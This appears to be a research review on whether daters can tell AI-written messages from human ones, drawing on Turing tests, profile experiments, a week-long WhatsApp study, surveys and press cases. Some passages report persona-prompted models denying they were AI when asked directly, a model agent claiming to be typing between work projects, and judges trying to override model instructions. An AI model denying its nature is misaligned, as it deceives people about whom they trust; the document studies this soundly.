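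Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experience. Language models learn from what people have written, which includes a great deal about being in love, so they have much to draw on when asked to describe it. In the 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. That was a two-party test with older models, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to rely on such questions now.

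The most accurate judges typed nonsense or a random remark, or tried to override the model's instructions. Few judges tried either approach. Jones and Bergen don't know whether these approaches worked by pushing the model outside ordinary conversation or whether the people who thought of them were better judges. The same doubt applies to the accuracy figures for every approach, because judges chose their own. In the 2024 test, judges who accused their partner of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but they may have made the accusation because they had already worked it out.

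The undergraduates also did better than the Prolific participants with nearly every approach, which suggests that the kind of question they asked was not the only thing that made the difference.

Judges most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typo or a "humanly" way of writing, and many just had a feeling. Judges were more accurate when they relied on how a partner handled questions, for example by always asking one back, or on a partner not knowing something an AI would know.

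The Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 judgements, only two of which were correct. One judge asked both partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The first said, in casual Finnish, not to worry so much about what others think, and to keep doing things you like even if they're a bit embarrassing. The second recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a slang verb form, but the human was the second.

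These judges did somewhat better when they relied on a partner's memories, tastes and feelings. They did better still when they relied on what they knew about language models, though they made only 24 judgements this way. Content might be more useful than style because it is more specific, as the Bitcoin answer shows. But a user can easily put specific facts into a prompt.

The players of the 2023 game had made similar mistakes. When they commented on spelling, they recognised bots only 54.7% of the time, because the developers had told some bots to misspell words. They recognised bots that used vulgar language only 52.1% of the time. They also misjudged each other, recognising rude humans as human in 87% of games but polite ones in only 69%. People on dating apps have good reason to be polite, so this mistake could easily happen there too.

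In a displaced Turing test, people read the transcript of someone else's test and can't ask their own questions, as a judge normally can. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports that these readers judged GPT-4 to be more human than actual people. When a match shows her chat to a friend, the friend is in much the same position as these readers.

### Whether knowing about AI makes a better judge

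In Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted judges' accuracy, and the fifteen-minute test gave the same result. Age, gender and education didn't consistently predict accuracy either. Jones and Bergen's 2024 test also found no effect of knowledge or chatbot use, although older judges were somewhat less accurate.

However, in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, people who knew more about language models, and people who had played more games, were more accurate. That game revealed the partner's identity after each round, so players could learn from their mistakes, whereas the three-party test gave no feedback between rounds. People who were good at the game may also have been more likely to keep playing. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but no better at identifying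 the human's.

Daters very rarely find out whether they were chatting with a machine. A dater who ends a chat because she suspects a chatbot will probably never know if she was right, and one who suspects nothing may not find out either. So even if people can learn to recognise machines, using dating apps may not teach them to.

### From the game to a dating app

In 73% of 254 five-minute games, students and paid participants judged GPT-4.5, given one persona prompt, to be the human instead of a real person. This is the source of the claim that AI fools dating partners 73% of the time, but none of the participants was looking for a date. Without the persona prompt, the same model won 36% of its games. The judges had to pick one of the two, so a win shows that a judge found the model more human than the person, and the judge might have had doubts about both.

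The judges had three advantages that a match usually lacks, and the first was a warning that they might be talking to a machine. A match who has no reason to think about chatbots may not look for one, and Jones and Bergen think their results probably understate how often machines could deceive people in ordinary life. An unsuspecting match should have lower sensitivity than the judges, but also a lower false positive rate, because she will accuse fewer real people of being machines.

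Judges in a three-party test also know that exactly half of their partners are machines, whereas a match doesn't know how common machines are on her app. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues withheld this information in a small experiment with 17 people and 19 language models (*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 2026). They put participants into three-minute group chats of four without saying how many were human, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

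Finally, the judges could compare the machine with a human. Someone on a dating app can make some comparison if she is chatting with several people at once, but she can't be sure that any of them writes his own messages.

A match is also a stranger to the person she is chatting with, so a model doesn't have to sound like him in particular. Even friends can find it difficult to tell whether they are chatting with the person they know. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and asked 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart in a chat about a set topic. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to rule out guessing. The rules discouraged questions that only the real person could answer. Friends would surely ask such questions outside an experiment, but a match in her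 first week has hardly any to ask.

Turing tests are also tests of automated chat, since no person reads the judge's messages before the machine replies. With AI-assisted messages, the user can delete a sentence that sounds wrong, and if the match types nonsense, he can answer it himself. Judges who struggle to detect a machine on its own would probably find it harder to detect a person using one. The question would also be different, because there really is a human in the chat.

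Results from speech suggest that machines are hard to detect partly because the conversation is in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogues, human judges were right about 84% of the dialogues between a human and a machine but only 70% of those between two humans, so they often suspected real people too.

A dating match has some advantages over the judges in these games. She cares more about the answer than a participant who is playing for course credit, and she sees far more messages. A typical chat in the fifteen-minute test had 22 messages, while a week on an app can produce a hundred. Over that week, she may notice that the other person's story has changed, or that he never remembers what she told him. No judge in these games had more than a couple of hours, so the games can't show how much a longer chat helps. Only one experiment has tried chats that last seven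 days.

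## Experiments with dating profiles and week-long chats

Researchers have run experiments on dating profiles with thousands of readers and on week-long chats with 22 people. Both situations differ from a Turing test, where the judge can ask questions and knows she is looking for a machine. Someone on a dating app first judges a profile, which she can only read, and then chats for days, perhaps without ever thinking of chatbots.

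### Real and generated dating profiles

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read short self-descriptions and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half of the profiles in the main experiments really were AI-generated, unlike those in the earlier study of trust in Airbnb hosts, which Jakesch also led.

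The three main experiments used profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and daters. For the dating experiment, the team took 1,000 real self-descriptions from OkCupid, each 60 to 90 words long. They generated another 1,000 with a version of GPT-3 (an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT) that they had trained further on nearly 60,000 OkCupid profiles. A thousand Americans then read 12 profiles each, knowing that AI had generated some of them.

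One real profile came from a school social worker who missed the seasons in the Midwest and admitted to sometimes eating ice cream for dinner. A generated profile described a person who had just moved to the city, hardly knew anyone and wanted to meet someone "without any drama".

Readers in the three main experiments were right 50% to 52% of the time, and guessing would have made them right half the time. In the dating experiment, half of the participants could earn an extra $3, more than double their basic pay, by getting at least nine of the 12 profiles right. Their accuracy was 51.6%, no better than that of participants without the offer. In the experiment with freelancers, half of the participants were told after each answer whether they had been right. Their accuracy was 51.2%, no better than that of participants without feedback, although 12 profiles is very little training.

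Readers typically spent about 14 seconds on a profile, but those who took longer weren't more accurate. Technical knowledge made no difference. People over 50 did best, but they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 51% for younger people and the 50% expected from guessing.

### Cues that mislead readers

The participants agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random, which suggests that they shared some ideas about what AI writing looks like. Jakesch and colleagues looked for those ideas by comparing each profile's features with readers' verdicts and with its real source.

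| Feature of the profile | Readers tended to think | More common in profiles by |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Conversational words | Human | Humans |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | Humans |
| Long words | AI | Humans |
| Unusual word pairs | AI | Humans |
| Contractions, such as "I'm" | Human | AI |
| "I" and "me" | Human | Neither |
| Mentions of family | Human | Neither |

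Readers correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI but gave them too little weight. Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be AI-generated, yet readers were only 8% more likely to call them AI. Readers also took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although profiles with mistakes were more often human. In explaining their answers, some participants attributed mistakes to a poor AI and others to a fallible person.

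To test whether readers could notice the useful signs, the researchers asked another 1,300 people to mark profiles that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, but not to judge who had written them. A simple rule that called a profile AI-generated if at least a third of its readers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. The participants who tried to identify AI directly were right 51.7% of the time, so they would have done better to rely on those two signs alone.

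The researchers then exploited readers' mistaken ideas by training software to predict which profiles people would take for human. They generated a large number of new profiles and kept the top-scoring fifth. In three further experiments, readers took these profiles for human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people. One of them begins "hey i moved to sf about 2 years ago" and then mentions exploring the city, food and travel. It is unmemorable, but it is chatty and in the first person, as readers expected of a human.

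The effect resembles that of the persona prompt in the Turing tests, and a dater can produce it without special software. If he asks a chatbot for ten versions of his bio and keeps the one that sounds least like a chatbot, he makes the same kind of selection by hand. A user who picks one of three suggested replies does too.

### Newer models and experienced readers

GPT-3 and the older GPT-2, which generated the Airbnb profiles, are several generations behind current models. Newer models write more coherently, so readers can probably no longer rely on nonsense to identify them. But a match today might still do better than those readers did. The researchers trained their models on real profiles from each site, so the output resembled what people there wrote. A quick request to ChatGPT doesn't involve that training, and many people have since learned to recognise the chatbot's usual style.

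Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, built on the profile study with newer models and found that the instructions given to the writer matter a great deal. They asked people and GPT-4 to advise a friend whose relationship was in trouble, for example because of cheating or a move to another continent. They gave some of the people, and GPT-4 in some runs, only this task. They also told the rest that readers would judge who had written the advice and that they should come across as human.

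New participants rated each text on a five-point scale from definitely AI-generated to definitely human-written. The researchers summarised the ratings with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen human text has a higher rating than a randomly chosen AI text, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every human text was rated above every AI text.

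The AUC was 0.83 when GPT-4 had only the basic task and 0.62 when it was also told to seem human. With the same change, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.63 in one repeat of the experiment and from 0.88 to 0.69 in another. These figures use the average rating from about three readers per text, so one reader alone would probably do worse. Human writers who were told to seem human didn't seem any more human than those who weren't.

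The kind of text also mattered. When the task was to describe the friend's relationship rather than give advice, the AUC was only 0.60 even without the instruction to seem human. This fits the poor results with OkCupid profiles, since a dating profile is mostly description. A reply to a match who has had an awful day is more like advice, so an unedited ChatGPT answer may be easier to recognise there.

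Too much empathy can also make a reply look artificial. In a further experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o to show empathy in half of the runs. Readers found that advice more empathetic but less human, rating it 2.62 out of 5 for humanness, against 3.02 for advice without the instruction. A user who asks for a more caring reply may get one that his match likes but suspects a model wrote.

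Some readers recognise AI-written text much better than the participants in the profile study did. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that frequent users recognise AI-written articles accurately. About half of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, and over a third mentioned sentence structure, such as a habit of listing three things. A quarter mentioned grammar and punctuation, with perfect grammar taken as a sign of AI and small errors as a sign of a person. The readers of dating profiles had tended to take errors as a sign of AI.

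This skill probably wouldn't help a match much. Frequent users noticed repeated phrases in AI articles, as well as conclusions that tended to be repetitive and too optimistic. A message about Friday's plans is too short for the same phrase to come up four times, and it has no conclusion.

People have done less well in studies of shorter texts. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 people to tell bots' posts from humans' posts in discussion threads. The participants did poorly, although AI-written text could still make them uncomfortable. A vague sense that something is off may therefore be worth noticing, but people who have it often can't say which post caused it.

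In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people read pairs of online discussions, one real and one simulated, and picked the real one 61% of the time. Accuracy was lower for very short discussions, improved with length, then fell back to about chance once a discussion reached 16 posts, perhaps because readers lost concentration. These were public discussions between several people, and the readers were not taking part. A match reads messages addressed to her, one at a time, so she may pay closer attention, but she also has less text to judge when she decides how to answer.

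### Readers who have had no warning

All of the readers so far knew they were looking for AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what people think of a sender when nobody has mentioned AI. They asked 647 people to imagine receiving an email in one of four situations, some personal and some professional. They told one group that the sender had written the email himself, another that AI had generated it, and a third that there was no way to know. They told the fourth group nothing about AI.

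Participants thought much less of the sender when they knew he had used AI. Those who heard nothing about AI judged him almost exactly as favorably as those who knew he had written the email himself, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

A reader who takes the possibility of AI seriously should judge the sender somewhere between the two known cases. Zhu and Molnar express this as a weighted average:

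*I* = *p*<sub>H</sub> × *I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub> × *I*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *I*<sub>H</sub> is her impression of someone she knows wrote the message, *I*<sub>AI</sub> is her impression of someone she knows used AI, and the two *p*s are how likely she thinks each case is. To take invented numbers, if she would give a man 80 points for writing the message himself and 40 for using AI, and she thinks there is a one-in-four chance he used AI, she should give him 70. People who heard nothing about AI formed impressions as if that chance were zero, which in this example means giving him 80. People who were reminded that he might have used AI also formed a better impression than the researchers thought justified.

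The emails were imaginary, and the participants had nothing to lose by trusting the sender. Someone deciding whether to meet a stranger might think harder. But the result suggests that using AI isn't enough to make people wonder about other people's messages.

Wellyanto and colleagues ran a similar test in live chat, using an imitation game with 20 friends of the researcher. The friends knew that someone might be impersonating him, but they expected it to be another friend and didn't know that a machine was playing. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six said they had suspected it. That count is probably too high, since the question itself may have suggested the idea to some of them. The researchers also have no comparable figure for how often the friends suspected a human player.

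The friends had noticed many oddities, including too many emojis, the same greeting three times in the same format, and a failure to hit back at an insult the real man would never have let pass. None of those who suspected AI mentioned the speed of the replies. But the game let them attribute anything strange to a friend doing a bad impression. People chatting with a dating match also have innocent explanations for odd messages, since the match may be nervous, busy at work or writing in a second language.

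These chats lasted at most ten minutes, and the system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. A newer model might make fewer of these mistakes, but a longer chat would give people more time to notice them.

### Seven days on WhatsApp

Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed scam workers, ran the only seven-day experiment so far. They tested whether a language model could do the trust-building part of a romance scam.

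The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each would chat with two people. One partner was a person working for the researchers. The other was a language-model agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in a supporting role. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, using only text on WhatsApp. Both partners were of the opposite gender to the participant and had similar instructions for building trust, but the conversations were to stay platonic.

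At the end of the week, the 22 people who completed the study answered questions about how much they trusted and felt connected to each partner. They trusted the model more (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if people generally trusted both partners equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and connection. The model also scored higher on reliability and on a separate scale of trust in online conversations, but those differences could be due to chance.

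Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. One described it as a very good listener who was interested in everything they said. Another called its company "almost addictive".

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of participants and the human partners 18%, or about ten people compared with four. But the model recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and they gave different stories about why. Some people may have had more use for a productivity app, and with so few participants, a handful of them could account for much of the gap.

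The human partners may also have been easy to outperform. They were recruited from the university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. A professional scammer has months of practice, and a man who really likes his match has more reason to write back than either a scammer or a recruit. The experiment shows that people can grow attached to a model within a week while thinking it is human. It is much weaker evidence that models are better at building attachment than people who are trying hard.

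The researchers recruited a small sample through a university and their own networks. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew. Gressel and colleagues say these people left because of time or lack of interest, not because of any harm, but some might have lost interest because they suspected that one partner was artificial. If so, the people who remained would be less suspicious than those who left.

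The participants also had unusually good reasons to trust their partners. Researchers had assigned the partners, who introduced themselves as part of the study team, whereas nobody vouches for a stranger on a dating app. The study also banned calls, voice messages and photos, so the model never had to explain why it didn't call. On an app, a partner who never calls might look suspicious. Participants on a real app might therefore have been more doubtful, but they might also have been more forgiving because they hoped for a relationship.

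### How the doubts ended

Some participants wondered whether they were chatting with an AI, usually because their partner seemed to know too much about too many things. One participant became suspicious because the answers were so "nice and caring". Kleinberg and colleagues found the same combination of more empathy and less humanness in relationship advice. The participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer. The partner replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him.

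According to Gressel and colleagues, nearly everyone who had doubts decided their partner was human. The model made some bad mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself twice. It apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that.

People forget names, and most of us would accept the same excuse from a friend. The participant who asked about AI had also spent days learning about the supposed man's job, parents and favourite foods. By then, each new detail could seem to confirm the earlier ones, although they all came from the same model. After learning that he was a language model, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

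The researchers also tested whether models would disclose that they were AI when asked directly. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same kind of human persona and asked each model five questions, 20 times each. Some were as simple as "Are you a bot?" Others included an objection that deceiving people is unethical or a statement that the person asking was uncomfortable talking to an AI. None of the models disclosed being an AI in any of their answers.

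The test used models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers reported the problem to the companies in August 2025, so newer models may behave differently. But the test gives participants in the week-long study less reason to be reassured by a partner's denial, which means very little if a model with a persona would give the same answer.

### Picking out the machine afterwards

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked them which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly.

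Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once you know about it. People who had explained away the model's slips during the week could now reinterpret them as signs of a machine. This plausibly explains why they hadn't reached the same conclusion earlier, but hindsight alone doesn't explain how they picked the right partner out of the two. If they had been guessing, about 11 would have been right, and the chance of 20 or more being right would have been about 1 in 16,500.

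So participants had noticed some real difference between their partners, though it isn't clear that the difference was in how human each one seemed. The announcement described the AI as "designed to build trust", and most participants had trusted one partner more and written to that partner far more often. They could have reached the right answer by naming the partner who seemed keener. On a dating app, someone using that method would suspect whichever match seemed most interested in them, even if that match was human.

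Still, this is the best evidence so far that a week of chat can help a match recognize a language model. In the three-party tests, judges usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human after five minutes. These participants chatted for seven days with two earlier models, and almost all of them identified the machine once they had to choose. The models, the instructions and the length of the chats all differ, so the comparison can't show how much the extra time contributed.

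What she lacks is the announcement that exactly one partner is a machine, which ruled out the most comfortable answer, that both are real.

### AI in real romance scams

In the experiment, a model handled the conversation alone, but the scam workers' accounts suggest that the compounds did not yet operate this way. Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders in detail about AI in late 2024, and all 34 interviewed from then on said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate, to improve the tone of their drafts, and to draft replies based on the chat history, then copied and pasted those replies.

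The messages were AI-assisted, but no insider reported a model running the whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage, without a person. Some compounds were experimenting with more automation, but using people held there by traffickers still cost less than using models.

Short video calls with face-swapping software were also routine. These interviews came through survivor networks, aid organisations and contacts in the field, so they can't show how common each practice is across all scams. They do show that scammers can keep up a week of fluent messages and make a short video call.

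### Why an unsuspecting match can miss what a judge would see

Unlike a judge in a Turing test, whose task is to decide who is human, a match first has to realise that her partner might be a machine. If she asks him and he denies it, she then has to decide whether to believe him. She can fail at either step even if she would have been a good judge in an experiment. For example, almost all of the WhatsApp participants could pick out the machine when asked, but hardly any had held on to their suspicions during the week.

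An unsuspecting match should wrongly accuse fewer real people of being language models than the judges did. The week-long study doesn't report how many participants came to doubt that their human partner was human, so it can't show how many false accusations a little more suspicion would have caused.

Daters now are probably more suspicious than the WhatsApp participants, who believed they had joined a study of online friendship, but less suspicious than the judges. Many have read about chatfishing, but they usually begin a chat hoping it will go well, which gives them a reason to accept an excuse about a busy day at work.

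## What daters report: surveys and individual cases

Surveys show how many daters say they use AI and how many think a match has used it on them. Press reports and daters' own accounts describe what made a match suspicious and sometimes whether the suspicion was correct. Unlike most of the experiments, this evidence comes from real dating, but nobody recorded which chats a model had written.

### How many daters use AI

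The most quoted figure is from the dating company Match (2025), which announced that 26% of US singles were using AI "to enhance their dating lives". It comes from the 2025 edition of Singles in America, a yearly survey that Match funds and runs with the Kinsey Institute, which studies sex and relationships. The research firm Dynata surveyed a demographically representative sample of 5,001 US singles aged 18 to 98.

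The announcement doesn't give the wording of the question. Its examples of AI use are building a better profile, writing a stronger opener and screening for compatibility. A woman who asks ChatGPT whether a man's profile suits her would presumably count as a user, even if she never sends him anything ChatGPT wrote. The announcement has no separate figures for people who use AI to write their replies or to automate a chat.

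Match also announced that use had grown by 333% in a year. The base was small, since only 6% of daters had used AI in the previous survey, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Releases 13th Annual ‘Singles in America’ Study*. Of those users, 43% had used it to help create their profile. The Next Web applies the 26% figure to all US adults, though the survey covered only single people.

A newer survey by Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and Match, comes closer to what happens in a chat. It covered about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39 in April and May 2026. About 64% said that AI helps them create a stronger profile, start conversations and keep them going, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026). But help with keeping a conversation going could range from a suggested topic to a finished reply. The Associated Press describes drafting messages and interpreting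 incoming ones as the most common use of AI in dating, and interpreting a message doesn't put any AI text into the chat.

Other surveys measure daters' willingness to use AI. CNA's *You, me and ChatGPT* reports that the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel surveyed more than 1,000 professionals in Singapore aged 21 to 35 and found that about nine in ten were open to using AI in their dating lives. Some of those who were open to it may never have tried it. The companies behind these surveys also offer AI features to daters, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI is popular.

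### How many daters think they have received it

Norton's *Romance Reimagined* (2025) found that 60% of current online daters believed they had had a dating-app conversation written by AI. This is the figure usually cited for suspicion, and it comes from a company that sells security software. Dynata surveyed 1,001 US adults for Norton's parent company, Gen, in December 2024.

The 60% figure covers only the current daters among the 1,001 adults, and Norton's announcement doesn't say how many there were or give the exact question. In Norton's (2025) results for 12 countries, between a fifth and a quarter of adults were using a dating app at the time. If the US share was similar, the 60% is based on roughly 220 to 250 people, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

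The 60% includes anyone who has suspected even one conversation, which matters more than the figure's margin of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone on an app has chatted with 30 people, all of them human and writing their own messages, and that each chat has a 3% chance of making them wrongly suspect AI. About 40% of daters (0.97<sup>30</sup>) would get through all 30 chats without a suspicion. The other 60% would tell a survey that they had chatted with AI, even though nobody had.

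Some of the 60% were surely right to suspect AI. Some had probably chatted with scammers' bots, since 55% of the current daters said they came across suspicious profiles at least weekly. A dater who says that AI wrote a conversation could reasonably mean either a scammer's bot or a real person who pastes in replies from ChatGPT.

Norton also showed daters a real photo and an AI-generated one, and only 46% could tell which was fake. That is a reason not to assume daters are right when they think a match's messages came from AI, though they may be better at judging text than photos.

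Scientific American presents Norton's 60% as support for Match's 26%. But Match's figure counts people who use AI for some part of dating, while Norton's counts people who believe they have encountered AI in a conversation, so the two would be compatible even if every suspicion were wrong. The 40% who reported no such conversation may have had one without noticing.

### Matches who suspected AI and got an admission

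Cleo Chua, a 27-year-old analyst in Singapore, matched on OkCupid with a man whose profile was thoughtful and who answered her in full sentences. After a few hours they moved to Telegram. She told CNA that every message he sent there had an em dash and italics. At first she thought he was just speaking very formally. Before she could ask, he stopped writing that way and his English became broken. When she confronted him, he replied that he was too lazy to text.

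Chua hadn't noticed anything during the hours they chatted on OkCupid. Telegram can display italics, so the move there may have exposed formatting that the dating app had hidden. The clearest sign came only because he stopped using the AI. If he had kept pasting its messages and removed the formatting, his formal tone would have been almost the only clue.

Bors' *A srác, akivel randizom, a ChatGPT-t használja válaszadásra* (2026), a Hungarian article, retells a woman's letter to an advice column about a man she had been seeing for a few months. She wrote to him about something important while he was at work. He answered almost at once and told her exactly what she wanted to hear, in paragraphs, with repeated key words and too many dashes. She recognised ChatGPT immediately, and he admitted using it. He had wanted to answer quickly and check that his reply sounded right.

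She had talked to him for months, in person and by phone, and knew that he used ChatGPT at work, so she had an advantage over someone in her first week of chatting with a match. The woman in The Daily Dot's *Woman Gets Love Letters From Her Date* had also met the sender, on a couple of dates. He regularly sent her long "morning inspiration" texts, and in one he hoped that she had woken up "feeling rested, peaceful". She asked him to write as himself, and he said that he didn't know how to express his feelings about her without ChatGPT.

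Breeanna Dobson's Hinge match had complimented her on her playlists. Before confronting him, she gave ChatGPT the message she had sent him, according to the Daily Dot's *Woman’s Viral Reddit Post Sparks Debate*, which appears to describe her case. ChatGPT replied that she had the "energy" of a film's main character walking through a grocery store to an indie soundtrack. The reply closely resembled his compliment, although he had used Claude, not ChatGPT, according to El Financiero. Her test showed that his line was typical of chatbots, but not how many men would have written something like it themselves.

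The Daily Dot reports that her match took offence but doesn't mention an admission, so anyone who read only that article would think her suspicion was unconfirmed. Some of the other unconfirmed cases may also have had outcomes that the press missed.

### Suspicion after meeting

Some people notice nothing until they meet their match in person. Rachel, a 36-year-old business owner, was included in Alexandra Jones's October 2025 report on chatfishing in The Guardian. She had spent three weeks getting to know a man on Hinge who seemed thoughtful and interested in her. When they met at a bar, she felt she was sitting opposite someone she had never spoken to. Futurism quotes her as saying "he knew basically nothing about me".

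Futurism states as fact that ChatGPT helped Rachel's match get the date. Newser's *How AI-Flavored Flirting Is Changing Online Dating* (2025) says only that she came to suspect it, and neither retelling mentions an admission. The evening was dull, but the man also didn't know things Rachel had told him. That is hard to explain if he had read her messages for three weeks, though he could have been nervous or have confused her with another match.

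Some second-hand evidence suggests that people can correctly suspect AI use when a match seems different in person. Savitha Ravindran, who works in public relations in Singapore, told CNA that some of her friends who prepare for dates with AI had been "called out" because they seemed different in person. The account comes from the users' side, so their use of AI is not in doubt. However, they had memorised answers to difficult questions, such as why an earlier relationship had failed, which isn't quite the same as having a model write the chat.

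Mara, a 32-year-old in Berlin, took even longer. Pitcher (2025) describes in Dazed how a man ended their relationship of a few months with an extremely long text, which Mara thought impersonal but not unusual. Weeks later, a friend mentioned that another woman had stopped texting the man because he used ChatGPT for the most basic replies. Mara reread his message and noticed the em dashes and suddenly perfect grammar, which now looked to her like evidence that ChatGPT had written it.

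### One user and thousands of matches

Aleksandr Zhadan, a software developer in Moscow, claimed in early 2024 that he had automated his chats on Tinder and become engaged to one of his matches. In Gizmodo's *This Guy Used ChatGPT to Talk to 5,000 Women on Tinder*, he says his program, which he updated as OpenAI released new models, chatted with 5,239 women. It could also arrange dates through his calendar.

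Reports differ on the number of dates and on when Zhadan's fiancée, Karina, learned about the program. Gizmodo gives more than 100 dates, while Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian IT developer finds future bride on Tinder using AI* (2024) gives 12. According to Gizmodo, Karina matched with him in December 2022 and learned about the program a few months into the relationship. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that Zhadan told another outlet he had informed her late in 2023. In Deccan Herald's *Russian man uses ChatGPT to get girlfriend on Tinder*, she learned about it only when they applied to marry.

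The blog post *One True Love* gives reasons to doubt other parts of Zhadan's story besides the dates. One version of the program supposedly approved 353 profiles and chatted with 160 of the women, a match rate of 45%, when estimates of the usual rate run from 4% to 14%. A reader objected that Russia has many more single women than single men. The 12 dates may all come from this version, since the post gives its success rate as 7.5%, which is 12 out of 160. Bettors on a prediction market put the chance that the full story was true at about 15%, after several of them had argued that Zhadan had at least recreated some of his material afterwards.

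If the story is broadly true, the program made mistakes that a match could notice. It invited one woman for a long walk in the woods within the first few messages. It promised another that Zhadan would bring flowers and chocolate, but he didn't know about the promise and arrived with neither. The woman cooled towards him, but Gizmodo doesn't report that she suspected a program. She could easily have thought he was forgetful or cheap.

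Karina told Gizmodo that she was shocked but not angry. By her account, ChatGPT had written to her for the first few months, so she apparently went on several dates with Zhadan without realizing it. None of these reports covers what the other women knew. Any who suspected a program could have stopped replying, and to Zhadan this would have looked like any other failed chat.

His case also shows why a survey of users can't measure the base rate of AI-written chats. Suppose 10,000 women on an app each chat with 20 men, and one man automates chats with 5,000 of them. A survey would probably miss him because he is a single user. Yet he accounts for 2.5% of the women's 200,000 chats, and half of the women have chatted with his program.

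### Robert Epstein's two chatbots

Daters worried about hidden chatbots long before ChatGPT. The psychologist Robert Epstein should have been hard to fool, since he had directed the Loebner Prize competition, a yearly Turing test, in the early 1990s. In *From Russia, with Love* (2007), he describes exchanging emails for nearly four months with a woman he calls Ivana, whom he had found through an online dating service. She wrote warmly in choppy English and soon admitted that she lived in Russia, although her profile listed California.

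After two months Epstein became concerned because they never spoke by phone and she stayed vague about meeting. Her emails kept returning to her mother and her friends, and she ignored his remark about Vladimir Putin. In January she mentioned a walk in a park. Epstein looked up the weather in her city and found heavy snow and a temperature of 12°F (−11°C). He asked her about it and got no answer. Finally he sent her a line of random letters, signed with love, and she replied with another long email about her mother.

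Epstein concluded that Ivana was a computer program, but he doesn't report that anyone confirmed this. His test is good evidence that nobody was reading his emails, but a human scammer who sent the same prepared emails to hundreds of men would have ignored the random letters too. A current language model would be harder to expose this way, because it can respond to a remark about Putin or a question about the snow.

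Epstein says he believed the machine was a woman for so long because he wanted to think that a beautiful woman cared about him, and because its poor English made him expect less of its replies. Chua, by contrast, detected the man through his broken English.

Epstein told Radiolab that not long afterwards he was corresponding with someone else he took for a woman when a programmer in Britain contacted him. The programmer knew who Epstein was and told him he had been writing to a chatbot the programmer had made. Epstein hadn't suspected this one, and he thought there might have been other chatbots. His earlier suspicion was never conclusively confirmed.

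### Which signs led to an admission

The table sorts the signs in these cases by whether the sender, or someone close to the sender, acknowledged using AI.

| Sign | Cases with an acknowledgement | Cases without a reported one |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change of style | Chua's match; Dobson's match | A Reddit user whose match changed his sentences when challenged |
| Dashes, italics or neat paragraphs | Chua's match; the man in the Hungarian letter | |
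| Formal, polished or generic wording | Chua's match; Dobson's match; the morning texts | "Your smile is effortlessly captivating", an opener in The Guardian's report |
| Very fast reply | The man in the Hungarian letter | |
| Mismatch in person | Ravindran's friends, second-hand | Rachel's match |
| Chatbot's advice left in a message | | A message to Michael Tan |
| Ignored questions | | Epstein's Ivana |

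Besides an acknowledgement, chatbot text left in a message by mistake is also good evidence. Michael Tan, a 24-year-old student, told CNA about a message that still contained the line "Here's how you can reply to him to show your enthusiasm." Such a line is hard to explain innocently and is stronger evidence than most of the other signs in the table, but it appears only when the user is very careless.

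Of the signs that depend on judgement, a change of style has the most support. Daters look for it by comparing a person's messages with each other, so it doesn't count against someone who always writes formally. But in Dobson's case the change came after she had accused her match, so it can't have been what made her suspicious. A change of style also appears only when a user stops using AI or uses it for just some messages.

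Dashes and formal wording have led to correct suspicions, but this doesn't show that they are reliable signs. Their reliability depends on how often they also appear in messages that people write themselves, and these stories contain almost no such messages. The profile experiments by Jakesch and colleagues could test such signs because the researchers knew who had written every profile.

### The chats nobody noticed

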